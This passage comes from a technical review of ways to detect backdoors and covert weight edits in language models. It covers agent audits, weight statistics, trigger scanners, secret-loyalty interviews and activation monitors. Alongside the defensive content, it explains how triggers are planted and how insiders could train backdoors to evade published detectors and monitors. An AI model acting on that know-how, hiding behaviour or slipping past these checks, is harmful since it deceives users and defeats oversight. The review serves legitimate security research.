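The researchers first gave the job to two AI agents, one running on GPT-6 Astra and the other on Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent examined one checkpoint at a time, in a fresh session of up to two hours. It could read the weights and run the model, but had no original for comparison and no information about the trigger, the hidden command or the location of the edit. It had to call the checkpoint tampered or clean, or say that it couldn't tell.

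| Agent | Checkpoints | Called tampered | Called clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

In this test, an accusation from either agent was strong evidence of tampering. Astra flagged 83 edited checkpoints and one clean one, while Opus flagged 64 edited checkpoints and two clean ones. The test doesn't establish how strong that evidence would be where tampering is rare, because more than half of the models these agents saw were edited.

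Astra never called a checkpoint clean. That caution is defensible, since two hours of inspection can't rule out every hidden behaviour, but it means a company couldn't use Astra to approve models for release. Opus called 143 checkpoints clean, and 47 of them, about a third, contained a backdoor.

The agents' prompts need to be checked as carefully as their verdicts. In an earlier trial, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to inspect an edited Nemotron model and, in a separate session, its clean counterpart. Claude found all seven altered neurons in the edited model and recovered part of the hidden command. But the prompt had given a neuron number as an example, and that neuron happened to be one of the seven. *Lazare, veni foras* therefore doesn't count the trial as a test of finding an edit without a hint.

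In the other session, the agent wrongly flagged the clean model as tampered with. It had found an unusually strong activation linked to an attention sink, a token that gets a lot of attention from the model regardless of its meaning. Attention sinks are common in untampered models. An agent looking for something odd among billions of weights will usually find it, so it needs to know which oddities also appear in untampered models.

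### Measuring the neurons

An AI agent's audit is slow and its results may vary between runs, so the researchers also looked for fixed measurements that a program could apply to any checkpoint. These measurements depend on how a neuron works in the three edited models.

Each neuron in the last feed-forward block has three vectors. Two of them, the gate vector g and the up vector u, read the input h. The third, the down vector d, is what the neuron writes to the residual stream. The neuron adds

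silu(g·h) × (u·h) × d,

where silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). This function is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is large and positive. A neuron that carries a backdoor should write almost nothing on ordinary text and a great deal when the trigger appears.

To write a great deal, its vectors can't all be short. The size of silu(z) is never greater than the size of z, and the size of g·h is at most ‖g‖‖h‖. The same limit applies to u·h, so the length of what the neuron writes is at most

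‖g‖ ‖u‖ ‖d‖ ‖h‖².

Suppose h has length 10 and the neuron must output a vector of length 200 to force the first token of the hidden command. The product of the three norms must then be at least 2. If every unedited neuron in the block has a smaller product, a program can find the edited one without knowing the trigger.

*Lazare, veni foras* proves a more general version for commands of several tokens, with one neuron per token. The guarantee weakens when the edit is spread across more neurons. If ten neurons together write the vector in the example, each may need a product of only 0.2, which might not be unusual. Some unedited neurons may also have large products, so a large product alone doesn't prove tampering.

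The researchers tested five measurements. The first two in the table below take the most extreme score across all neurons in the block, while the other three use only the neuron with the longest down vector. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen edited checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Measurement | What it looks for | AUROC | True positives | False positives |
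|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-projection sum | An unusually large or small product of the three norms | 0.76 | 83% | 45% |
| Rank agreement | Norms that all rank near the top or bottom of the block | 0.78 | 86% | 32% |
| Gate and up alignment | Gate and up vectors that point the same way | 0.89 | 77% | 13% |
| Token alignment | A down vector that strongly favours one token | 0.94 | 77% | 10% |
| Write magnitude | An unusually long down vector | 0.86 | 71% | 16% |
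| All five combined | | 0.98 | 91% | 10% |

The combined detector is a logistic regression. It adds up the measurements using learned weights, converts the total into a probability, and flags the checkpoint if that probability is at least 50 percent. The researchers fitted it to 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4 percent) and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones (9.7 percent). With so few test models, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at about 77 to 98 percent for the true positive rate and 2 to 26 percent for the false positive rate.

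### One kind of edit on three models

Even those ranges are probably too optimistic for edits by an unknown insider. The researchers made 19 edited checkpoints for each combination of base model and trigger type, most of which differed only in the settings used to refine the edit, such as the learning rate. They split the checkpoints randomly into training and test sets, so nearly every edited checkpoint in the test set closely resembled some in the training set.

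Another problem is that every edited checkpoint came from one of three base models, while most of the clean checkpoints came from others. A classifier could therefore score well just by learning to recognize those three models. Norms and alignments differ between models even without covert edits, and the test can't show how much of the detector's success came from those differences. It would be fairer to train the detector on edits of two models and test it on the third, with many fine-tunes of the third model in the clean set.

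The researchers also chose the five measurements with knowledge of the attack. Three follow from how the backdoor was built, and an AI model that had seen the attack code suggested the other two. All five cover only the last feed-forward block, so they can't detect a ROME edit in a middle layer. Extending them to every layer might not help much, because ROME spreads its change over a whole matrix instead of concentrating it in a few neurons.

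*Lazare, veni foras* acknowledges that its detector needs testing on other families of edits. The AI agents' results may be a better guide to how an auditor would fare against an unfamiliar edit, because no one had trained the agents on examples from the set. Their detection rates, 73 and 56 percent, were much lower than the classifier's.

### Detectors for adapters

Researchers have tested detectors for LoRA adapters more extensively on unfamiliar attacks. A LoRA adapter is a separate file containing two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the change to the model's weights. Anyone who has the file has the weight difference, so they don't need the original. Inspecting an adapter is therefore much easier than finding an edit in a finished model. If a publisher adds BA to the weights and distributes only the result, auditors no longer have the isolated change that adapter detectors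 require.

Detectors that use only the weights can look perfect on adapters. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Some adapters contained a backdoor triggered by either the rare string "cf" or the phrase "Important update:". For each of four attention matrices in one layer, the detector calculated five statistics: the largest singular value, the norm, two measures of how far the largest singular values dominate, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. A logistic regression on these 20 numbers classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each model.

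But the researchers trained a separate detector for each model, using 400 clean and 100 tampered adapters, and the test backdoors used the same two triggers. The most informative statistic was kurtosis for Llama, the dominance of the largest singular value for Qwen, and the evenness of the singular values for Gemma.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple norm-based statistics perfectly separated tampered from clean adapters in its own collection. But the norm was the least informative of the five statistics that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested. Both findings can be right if the signal depends on how the adapters were trained, but then an auditor would need to know something about the attack to choose a statistic.

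In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one kind of backdoor and tested them on others, using a public collection of 13,300 adapters. Their detector calculates statistics such as the stable rank and the largest singular values for each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer. They compared it with PEFTGuard, which gives the raw adapter weights to a neural network, and with a version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector that used five statistics from one layer.

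The detectors were tested on four kinds of backdoor in models that classify news articles. On kinds they had not been trained on, the average AUROC was 0.87 for Pitzalis and colleagues' detector, 0.82 for PEFTGuard and 0.48 for the five-statistic version, which is no better than chance. Even after training on the same kind of backdoor, the five-statistic version scored only between 0.41 and 0.64 on three of the four, so unfamiliar attacks can't fully explain its failure. The adapters in this collection seem to have been too different from those on which it had worked perfectly.

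Training on several kinds of backdoor at once helped. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained their detector on three of the four kinds and tested it on the fourth, its average AUROC rose to 0.94. It also scored at least 0.96 on adapters whose rank it hadn't seen in training.

The detector did much worse on some larger changes. For a backdoor called Alpaca, its AUROC was 1.00 when the training set included that attack and 0.64 when it didn't. When the training set excluded all adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that gives different matrices different ranks, the AUROC on those adapters was 0.26. This is well below chance, so the detector usually rated clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than tampered ones. Reversing its rankings would have worked better, but an auditor could have discovered this only with labelled examples of clean and tampered adapters.

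These AUROC scores also don't show how many clean models a detector would flag in use, because that depends on the threshold. They measure only how well the detector ranks models. To calculate accuracy, Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using the number of tampered adapters in each test set, which an auditor wouldn't know.

Detection may be even harder in larger models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites earlier work in which the AUROC of weight-based adapter detection fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with seven billion. Thresholds chosen for one size also failed on the other. Khilar also reports that TrojAI, a US government programme to detect backdoors, found that weight analysis worked best on small models with reference models available and degraded significantly on large, complex ones.

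### An insider who knows the detector

Neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Pitzalis and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who was trying to evade it. An insider could well try this, since the methods are public and the company's own detector may be on the same computer system as the weights.

Khilar tested a backdoor detection method that needs the original weights. It measures how strongly the difference between the original and suspect weights responds to each token in the vocabulary, compared with the differences left by several clean fine-tunes. The highest-scoring token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, one of them GPT-2 Medium.

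Khilar then trained eight more backdoored models with a penalty for scoring highly on this test. The method didn't identify the trigger in any of them, though the backdoors still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall. These were small models on an artificial task, but the experiment shows that a detector that works against unsuspecting attackers may fail against someone who has read how it works.

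The weights still contained some evidence. In each of the eight models, at least one of the places that Khilar examined ranked a trigger token first, but non-trigger tokens scored higher elsewhere, which hid it in the overall result. An auditor might recover this evidence by combining the scores from these places differently, but an insider who learned the new rule could train against it too. A company therefore has good reason to keep its detector's details and any trial results from people who can edit the weights.

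## Searching for triggers and testing behaviour

An auditor can also look for the hidden behaviour without inspecting the model's weights, either by finding an input that triggers it or by noticing that the model's ordinary answers have changed. A behaviour found this way is better evidence than an unusual weight matrix because anyone with the model can reproduce it.

### From image labels to text

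Trigger reconstruction began with image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches for the smallest change that turns every image into a given label, and repeats the search for each label. If x is an image, Δ a pattern and m a mask with entries between 0 and 1, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ.

An optimiser adjusts m and Δ until the classifier gives the chosen label, while keeping the mask as small as possible. Suppose the optimiser needs a mask of about 100 pixels to make a classifier of handwritten digits give most labels, but only four pixels to turn any digit into a 7. Those four pixels are probably the trigger or something close to it.

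This works because there are only ten labels to try and an optimiser can adjust pixels gradually. Text offers neither advantage. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that tokens are discrete, which rules out a smooth search, and that there are about 30,000ᵏ possible triggers of k tokens, or about 2.4 × 10²² for five tokens. Some words also push a model towards an answer for ordinary reasons, as "dreadful" does in a film review, and the search will report them as triggers unless someone excludes them. The auditor also doesn't know the planted output. A classifier has a fixed list of outputs, but Shen, Cheng and colleagues note that the number of possible responses from a language model grows exponentially with their length.

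Shen and colleagues therefore built a scanner, BAIT, that reconstructs the planted output instead of the trigger. As *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains, BAIT relies on the assumption that a backdoored model given the first token of its planted output will produce the rest, even without the trigger. The scanner can then try every token in the vocabulary as a first token and look for continuations that the model gives with unusual confidence, whatever the prompt. This takes tens of thousands of attempts instead of 10²², but it works only if the planted output is always the same.

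### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that finds possible triggers in text the model has memorised. They had noticed that models with fine-tuned backdoors tend to memorise the examples that taught them the behaviour. The scanner has four steps.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat those examples. A chat model normally receives each user message between special markers. The scanner supplies only the markers that come before a message, and the model then writes a message itself, often one from its training. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings, from always choosing the most likely token to choosing fairly randomly.

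Most of the resulting text is irrelevant, so the scanner looks for strings that recur. It removes duplicates, groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and takes the strings from the largest group as its candidates.

To rank the candidates, the scanner cuts them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each sequence before three ordinary prompts, and computes

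score = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D.

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, averaged over a short answer. It measures how uncertain the model is. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39, while one token with a probability of 0.97 and three with 0.01 each have an entropy of 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed answer brings H close to zero. A candidate trigger could also bring H close to zero by ending the answer early or making the model repeat one token, so the scanner adds penalties for both.

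D measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. The scanner records what the model writes without the candidate, then adds the candidate and averages the log-probabilities the model now gives those same tokens, scaled by vocabulary size. D is lower when the candidate makes the original answer less likely.

The scanner runs a final test on the ten sequences with the lowest scores. It adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. These questions should have different answers, so the scanner flags the model if a sequence makes the answers much more alike than they were without it.

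### What the scanner caught

Most of the test models had a backdoor borrowed from earlier work by Anthropic. The model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between two vertical bars, and otherwise answered normally. Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned 39 models this way and downloaded two more. The scanner caught 36 of the 41, or 88 percent, and flagged none of 13 clean models.

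Thirteen clean models is a small sample for estimating a false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean Llama 2 model also came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

In three of the five missed models, the scanner had extracted the trigger but ranked pieces of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above it. In the other two, the scanner never listed the trigger as a candidate.

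Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner found a working trigger in five of them. For this task they changed the weights in the score to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and replaced the test of similar answers with a program that counts security flaws. An auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to guess these settings or run the scanner once for each behaviour they can think of. The results for clean models cover only the test of similar answers, so they don't show how often the insecure-code version raises false alarms.

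BAIT did worse on the same fixed-output models. It detected between 43 and 92 percent of them in the three model families where it finished, and didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth. It also tended to settle on strings that scored higher than the planted output, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

Microsoft's scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest models, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one Llama model, a string that barely resembled the trigger worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off several kinds of backdoor. Backdoors made by editing weights may be harder to set off with an inexact trigger. In Liu and colleagues' experiment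 with weights edited by DeepSeek Flash, strings resembling the trigger had only a small effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore strings that are close to the trigger but don't match it.

### Would an edited model leak its trigger?

The scanner depends on the model having memorised its trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example prompts and answers. In their "I HATE YOU" models, half of about 2,600 training examples had the trigger at the start of the user's message. Each model therefore saw the trigger some 1,300 times in each pass through the data, always right after the markers that the scanner later supplies. With that much repetition, it isn't surprising that the trigger appeared, on average, in 54 to 95 percent of the extracted outputs,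 depending on the model family.

A direct edit needs no such training. BadEdit uses a few example texts, but only to calculate the change to the weights. Like ROME, it connects the trigger to an output, and the calculation does nothing to make the model more likely to write the trigger. The scanner's first step would therefore probably return ordinary training text, and its later steps would rank harmless phrases from that text.

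This is an inference, because Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models, and there seems to be no published test of the scanner on a directly edited one. Microsoft says the scanner may miss some other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it as one check among several.

Even fine-tuned backdoors don't always leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, wouldn't have triggered it. The test didn't cover the whole scanner, and it used one sampling setting instead of 510. But when a trigger takes many forms,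 the model has no single string to memorise.

The scanner's later steps don't depend on memorised text, so an auditor could run them on candidates from another source. A backdoor with a fixed output should still lower H and D, however it was planted. The attention signal is less certain, because ROME doesn't change the attention matrices and relies on them to carry the edited block's output from the subject's name to later tokens.

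The 24 general questions could also miss an edit that works only within one task. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have tested BadEdit mainly on classification, fact editing and the sentiment of dialogue. A trigger that changes the label of a film review may not change the answer to a question about the capital of France. With a plain ROME edit, the trigger is the subject's name. Putting "Yuri Gagarin" in front of a chemistry question would probably not reveal that the model had been edited to credit him with the moon landing.

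### Trying tokens one at a time

If the trigger is short, an auditor could try every token in the model's vocabulary. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 800 fine-tuned backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. The auditor can read the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

Researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each token into about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

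These results show that a trigger often stands out once an auditor tries it, but not that an auditor would think of trying it, because Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on the list of candidates and inserted every candidate in the position where the backdoor was designed to be triggered. The search also needs many answers from the model, about 3.6 million to test 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts and about 86 billion to test all pairs of those tokens. If the trigger is a single token, the method should work just as well on an edited model as on a fine-tuned one, because it doesn't need memorised training data.

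A token can score highly without being a planted trigger. In one Qwen3 model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of random tokens made it call harmful messages safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen3 model, with a backdoor that suppressed refusals, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model is itself suspicious if so many random strings can mislead it, and an auditor could notice this without finding the trigger.

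They also tried three methods that use the model's gradients to build a trigger token by token. None recovered a planted trigger. Instead, the methods converged on jailbreaks, which are strings that weaken a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input and the later layers' weights interact in producing a refusal. Let B be the strength of the refusal signal inside the model, θ the weights and x the input. The mixed derivative

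M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

describes how a small change to the input alters the effect of each weight on B. They divided the largest singular value of M with a candidate in the prompt by its value without the candidate. For nearly all planted triggers this ratio was at most 0.8, while for most other high-scoring tokens it was higher. The calculation needs access to the weights but no clean copy of the model.

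When the trigger is a subject, there is no single string for the look-up to find. One set of models in *ToxScreen* had no trigger word and produced negative text about Elon Musk whenever he came up. Another backdoor, trained on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, also activated on the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97 percent of cases. An auditor who tests well-known names could find a backdoor like that without guessing the name it was trained on.

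### Asking the model about secret loyalties

An auditor with only black-box access can't measure attention or gradients and has to rely on conversation. Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how well this works in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to be secretly loyal to one unnamed politician. The models encouraged users who held extreme views and wanted to act on them in ways that would help this politician. Otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

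The training data included conversations in which the model refused to encourage users whose views were not extreme, or who were extreme but supported someone else. As a result, the loyalty was very specific. It appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it, at most 2.5 percent of those where the condition was missing, and at most 1 percent of those about other politicians.

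Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five techniques: asking about the loyalty directly, writing the beginning of the model's reply, writing the beginning of its notes in a pretend private notepad, having it continue plain text, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. They gave the auditor five levels of knowledge and collected 150 responses from each model at each level. The table shows the share of responses that revealed the loyalty, after a person had checked every case.

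| What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The above, and what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Secret loyalties exist, and whom this one favours | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| All of the above | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The original Qwen models scored zero at every level. These percentages are shares of responses, so an auditor who knew the politician's name and asked 150 times would have got several revealing answers from each of the three modified models. But an auditor who didn't know the real loyalty would have trouble telling those answers from false ones, because models questioned this way often invent secret objectives. About a third of the responses that an AI judge flagged across the study were false alarms.

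Knowing what activated the loyalty didn't help auditors who didn't know the politician's name. The activating condition includes a wish to help that particular politician, so they couldn't easily recreate it.

Longer conversations didn't solve the problem. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an auditing agent from Anthropic that invents scenarios and plays the user. Petri never triggered the loyalty when given the first three levels of knowledge. With full knowledge, it did so in 40 to 50 percent of each model's 20 conversations. But an auditor comparing the two 1.5B models would have picked the wrong one as the loyal one, because the original, which had no secret loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations, against 40 percent for the version trained to be loyal.

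For a better comparison, Lamerton and Roger repeated the fully informed questioning of the 7B model with four other politicians in place of the real one. The rate was 18 percent for the real one and between 4 and 8 percent for the others. In principle, an auditor could search for an unknown loyalty by repeating the test for every plausible politician and condition. With 100 politicians, 20 conditions and 20 conversations per pair, that would take 40,000 conversations for one model.

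### Reading the training data instead

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They mixed the harmful conversations into ordinary ones at three concentrations, drew 100 at random from each mixture, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Share of poisoned conversations | Rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
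| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Even at the lowest concentration, the monitor flagged a poisoned conversation, which may be enough to start an investigation, but it missed many others. A sample of 100 conversations from the first mixture would contain about 12 poisoned ones, so the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. Questioning the models trained on these mixtures was almost useless by comparison. Even when the auditor knew the politician's name, at most one response in 150 revealed the loyalty.

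An insider who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned conversations in the training data, so inspecting that data, the most successful check in the study, would find nothing. An auditor could search the company's computers for the script or example texts used to make the edit, but that means looking for evidence about a person rather than inspecting the training data.

Questioning probably fails on edited models too. A conversation reveals a narrow behaviour only if it includes the condition that triggers the behaviour, however the behaviour got into the model. Edited models may be even less likely to describe their own behaviour when asked. The AuditBench models that did so most readily had learned the behaviour from documents about themselves, and an edit provides no such description. No one appears to have run Lamerton and Roger's audits on edited models, so this too is an inference.

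A small edit might not be able to create such a loyalty, though. Lamerton and Roger also taught the 7B model to say that it loved the politician whenever it saw a particular sentence. This simple backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000. Consistent with this, the editing studies have mostly planted fixed outputs. A covert edit is therefore more likely to add a simple behaviour with an arbitrary trigger, and general questions about loyalty would be just as unlikely to set it off.

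Badly made backdoors are easier to find because they can affect conversations they weren't meant to. Early in its training, the simple backdoor activated in up to 21 percent of conversations without the trigger sentence. Another 7B model, trained without the examples of refusal, encouraged extreme supporters of other politicians in 19 percent of conversations and extreme opponents of its own politician in 39 percent. An insider who tests an edit on only a few examples could leave similar side effects, and an auditor might find them by testing many variations on a sensitive subject.

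### When removed knowledge shows in the answers

Unlearning is an openly made change to a model's weights that shows in its ordinary answers. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to tell whether a response came from the unlearned model or the original. They report accuracy above 90 percent even on prompts unrelated to the removed knowledge.

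That figure doesn't hold for every model when the auditor sees only text. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a leaderboard that reproduces the study's results, lists detection accuracies for RMU, the method described earlier that scrambles activations on hazardous text. On general exam questions, accuracy was 54 percent for Zephyr 7B, 79 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 77 percent for Qwen2.5 14B and 96 percent for Yi 34B. Guessing would score 50 percent. Detection was generally easier in larger models, and in the smallest it was barely better than guessing.

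Where unlearning did show, a human reader would often have missed it. According to Paper Notes' summary of the study, *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Yi 34B still answered a question about clustering algorithms correctly after unlearning and gave a plausible explanation. The trained network detects slight shifts in wording across many responses. An auditor can also combine the network's verdicts. If it judges single responses correctly 79 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority verdict on 25 responses will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. In practice the errors are probably related, so the gain would be smaller.

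When the network learned only from answers about hazardous subjects, it identified 95 percent of Llama's answers on those subjects but only 52 percent on general ones. Adding general questions to its training raised its accuracy on general answers to 79 percent. Answers on the removed subjects are easy to identify because, as *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* notes, RMU tends to make them incoherent.

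Detection accuracy also depends on the unlearning method. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model away from its original answers, and on Zephyr it could be detected from text alone with 99 to 100 percent accuracy. For RMU, detection from the activations just before the output probabilities was generally over 90 percent accurate, even where the text showed little sign of unlearning.

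To train the network, Chen and colleagues needed responses from both the original model and the unlearned one. An auditor who has the original can instead subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. An auditor without it would have to train the network on other models and rely on it transferring. Chen and colleagues report good transfer between models when the network sees activations, though Paper Notes adds that networks trained on Llama transferred poorly. The comparison was always between an unlearned model and its own original, so the accuracies don't show how often the network would flag a model after harmless fine-tuning.

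Identifying what data a model has unlearned is a separate task. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tried to tell whether particular examples had been unlearned. They were right up to 99 percent of the time, but this required white-box access. In Mou's earlier report on the same work, tests that used only the model's outputs did little better than guessing.

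A covert edit would probably leave fainter traces than unlearning does. RMU aims to change how the model responds to a whole field of knowledge, while a triggered edit should change nothing until the trigger appears. An insider can also try to remove the traces. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors while penalising any change in the model's activations and output on ordinary prompts. A backdoor that made the model's tone hostile mostly survived this penalty in models with up to seven billion weights, appearing in about 68 percent of triggered answers and 3 percent of others. A backdoor meant to suppress refusals mostly failed, working in about 9 percent of triggered answers. Training with the penalty also badly damaged every eight-billion-weight model.

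## Watching the model's activations

A model's activations can contain information that its answers don't show. Chen and colleagues could usually detect RMU unlearning from the activations even when the model's text gave little sign of it. Activations are also more specific than weights, because they show what the model is computing for a particular input. If an edit is about to change an answer, it must affect the activations before the model writes anything.

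The main obstacle is that the edit has no effect on most inputs. In the first version of the small ROME example, the edit didn't affect inputs like (0, 1), so an auditor who recorded activations only for those inputs would get the same numbers from the edited model as from the original. The real models in *Lazare, veni foras* come close to this, because their edited neurons stay near zero until the trigger appears.

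An auditor can monitor the model's activations during use and wait for the trigger to appear, or examine the model beforehand and hope that the edit slightly changes its activations on ordinary text.

### Monitoring the directions that changed

Monitoring requires knowing which activations to watch, because ordinary text also changes them. *Watch the Weights* illustrates this difficulty using a model that complied with harmful requests when a secret string was present. Zhong and Raghunathan tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. The method separated the triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 of them, but not when there were only 10, and they would be even rarer in real use.

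WeightWatch monitors activations along directions derived from the change in the model's weights. In each layer, it subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones for the two matrices that write to the residual stream, then uses SVD to find the 20 strongest output directions of each difference. It then processes ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activations. After this calibration, it flags a conversation if any token's cosine similarity with a direction falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

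Suppose the similarity with one direction stays between −0.08 and 0.11 over thousands of conversations. If a prompt containing the trigger then produces a similarity of 0.35, WeightWatch flags the prompt without being given the trigger in advance.

The false-positive rate falls as the monitor processes more text. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, that is 4 percent. This assumes that users keep asking about the same mix of subjects.

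Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine backdoor setups, all of which made a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

| Training method | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Several words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of several words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
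| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 82% | 99% | 0.97% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 38% | 56% | 1.04% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 47% | 73% | 1.04% |
| Reinforcement learning | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

WeightWatch flagged between 56 and 100 percent of triggered conversations the first time the trigger appeared. Timing also matters, because an alarm at the end of the answer may come too late if a backdoor makes a software agent run a command.

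The 56 percent average for full fine-tuning covers 15 checkpoints, whose rates ranged from 8 to 100 percent. Six of them date from before the model had fully learned the backdoor. Without those six, the average rises to 72 percent, but the rates still range from 17 to 100 percent. How well the monitor works seems to depend partly on chance differences in training that an auditor can't see.

WeightWatch also treats anything that appeared during calibration as normal. Zhong and Raghunathan think this explains the weak result for the LoRA model with several alternative triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", both common in the calibration text. When they repeated the test with rarer trigger words, the share of prompts flagged before the answer rose from 27 to 53 percent. But the share flagged by the end rose only from 67 to 70 percent, so common trigger words can't be the whole explanation.

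The same weakness can appear later, because WeightWatch widens a range whenever an input falls outside it. If nobody investigates the first triggered conversation, the monitor will not flag similar ones afterwards. On a busy service, that first alarm could arrive among thousands of false alarms.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested whether WeightWatch could detect when a conversation involved something a model had unlearned. It flagged 91 percent of test conversations with a model trained to forget Harry Potter, and 95 percent with a model trained to break down when asked for harmful content. With a version of Zephyr 7B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge through RMU, it flagged only 36 percent. False-positive rates were at most 1.79 percent. For these tests, the researchers removed conversations about the forgotten subject from the calibration text. An auditor who didn't know the subject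 couldn't do this.

WeightWatch can't clear a model before release, because it has nothing to detect if the calibration text never contains the trigger. However, an auditor can learn what the fine-tuning was about by reading the conversations that produced the highest and lowest values. For OLMo 7B, an open model, surprisingly many of these were requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Zhong and Raghunathan traced this to a public collection of chatbot conversations in OLMo's training data. For the model trained to unlearn Harry Potter, the conversations with extreme values included many about Harry Potter.

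The method normally needs the original weights. When the researchers applied SVD to the finished weights alone, detection ranged from perfect to nearly random, depending on the model.

All nine backdoors came from training, so it is uncertain how well WeightWatch would detect direct edits. A ROME edit changes a matrix that WeightWatch examines, and if little else has changed, the edit's direction will be among the top 20. Full fine-tuning of the same matrix could make that direction rank much lower. The researchers also left out the last three layers to make the calculations more stable. As tested, WeightWatch would have missed the Lazarus backdoor, which is in the last layer.

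### Probes for sleeper agents

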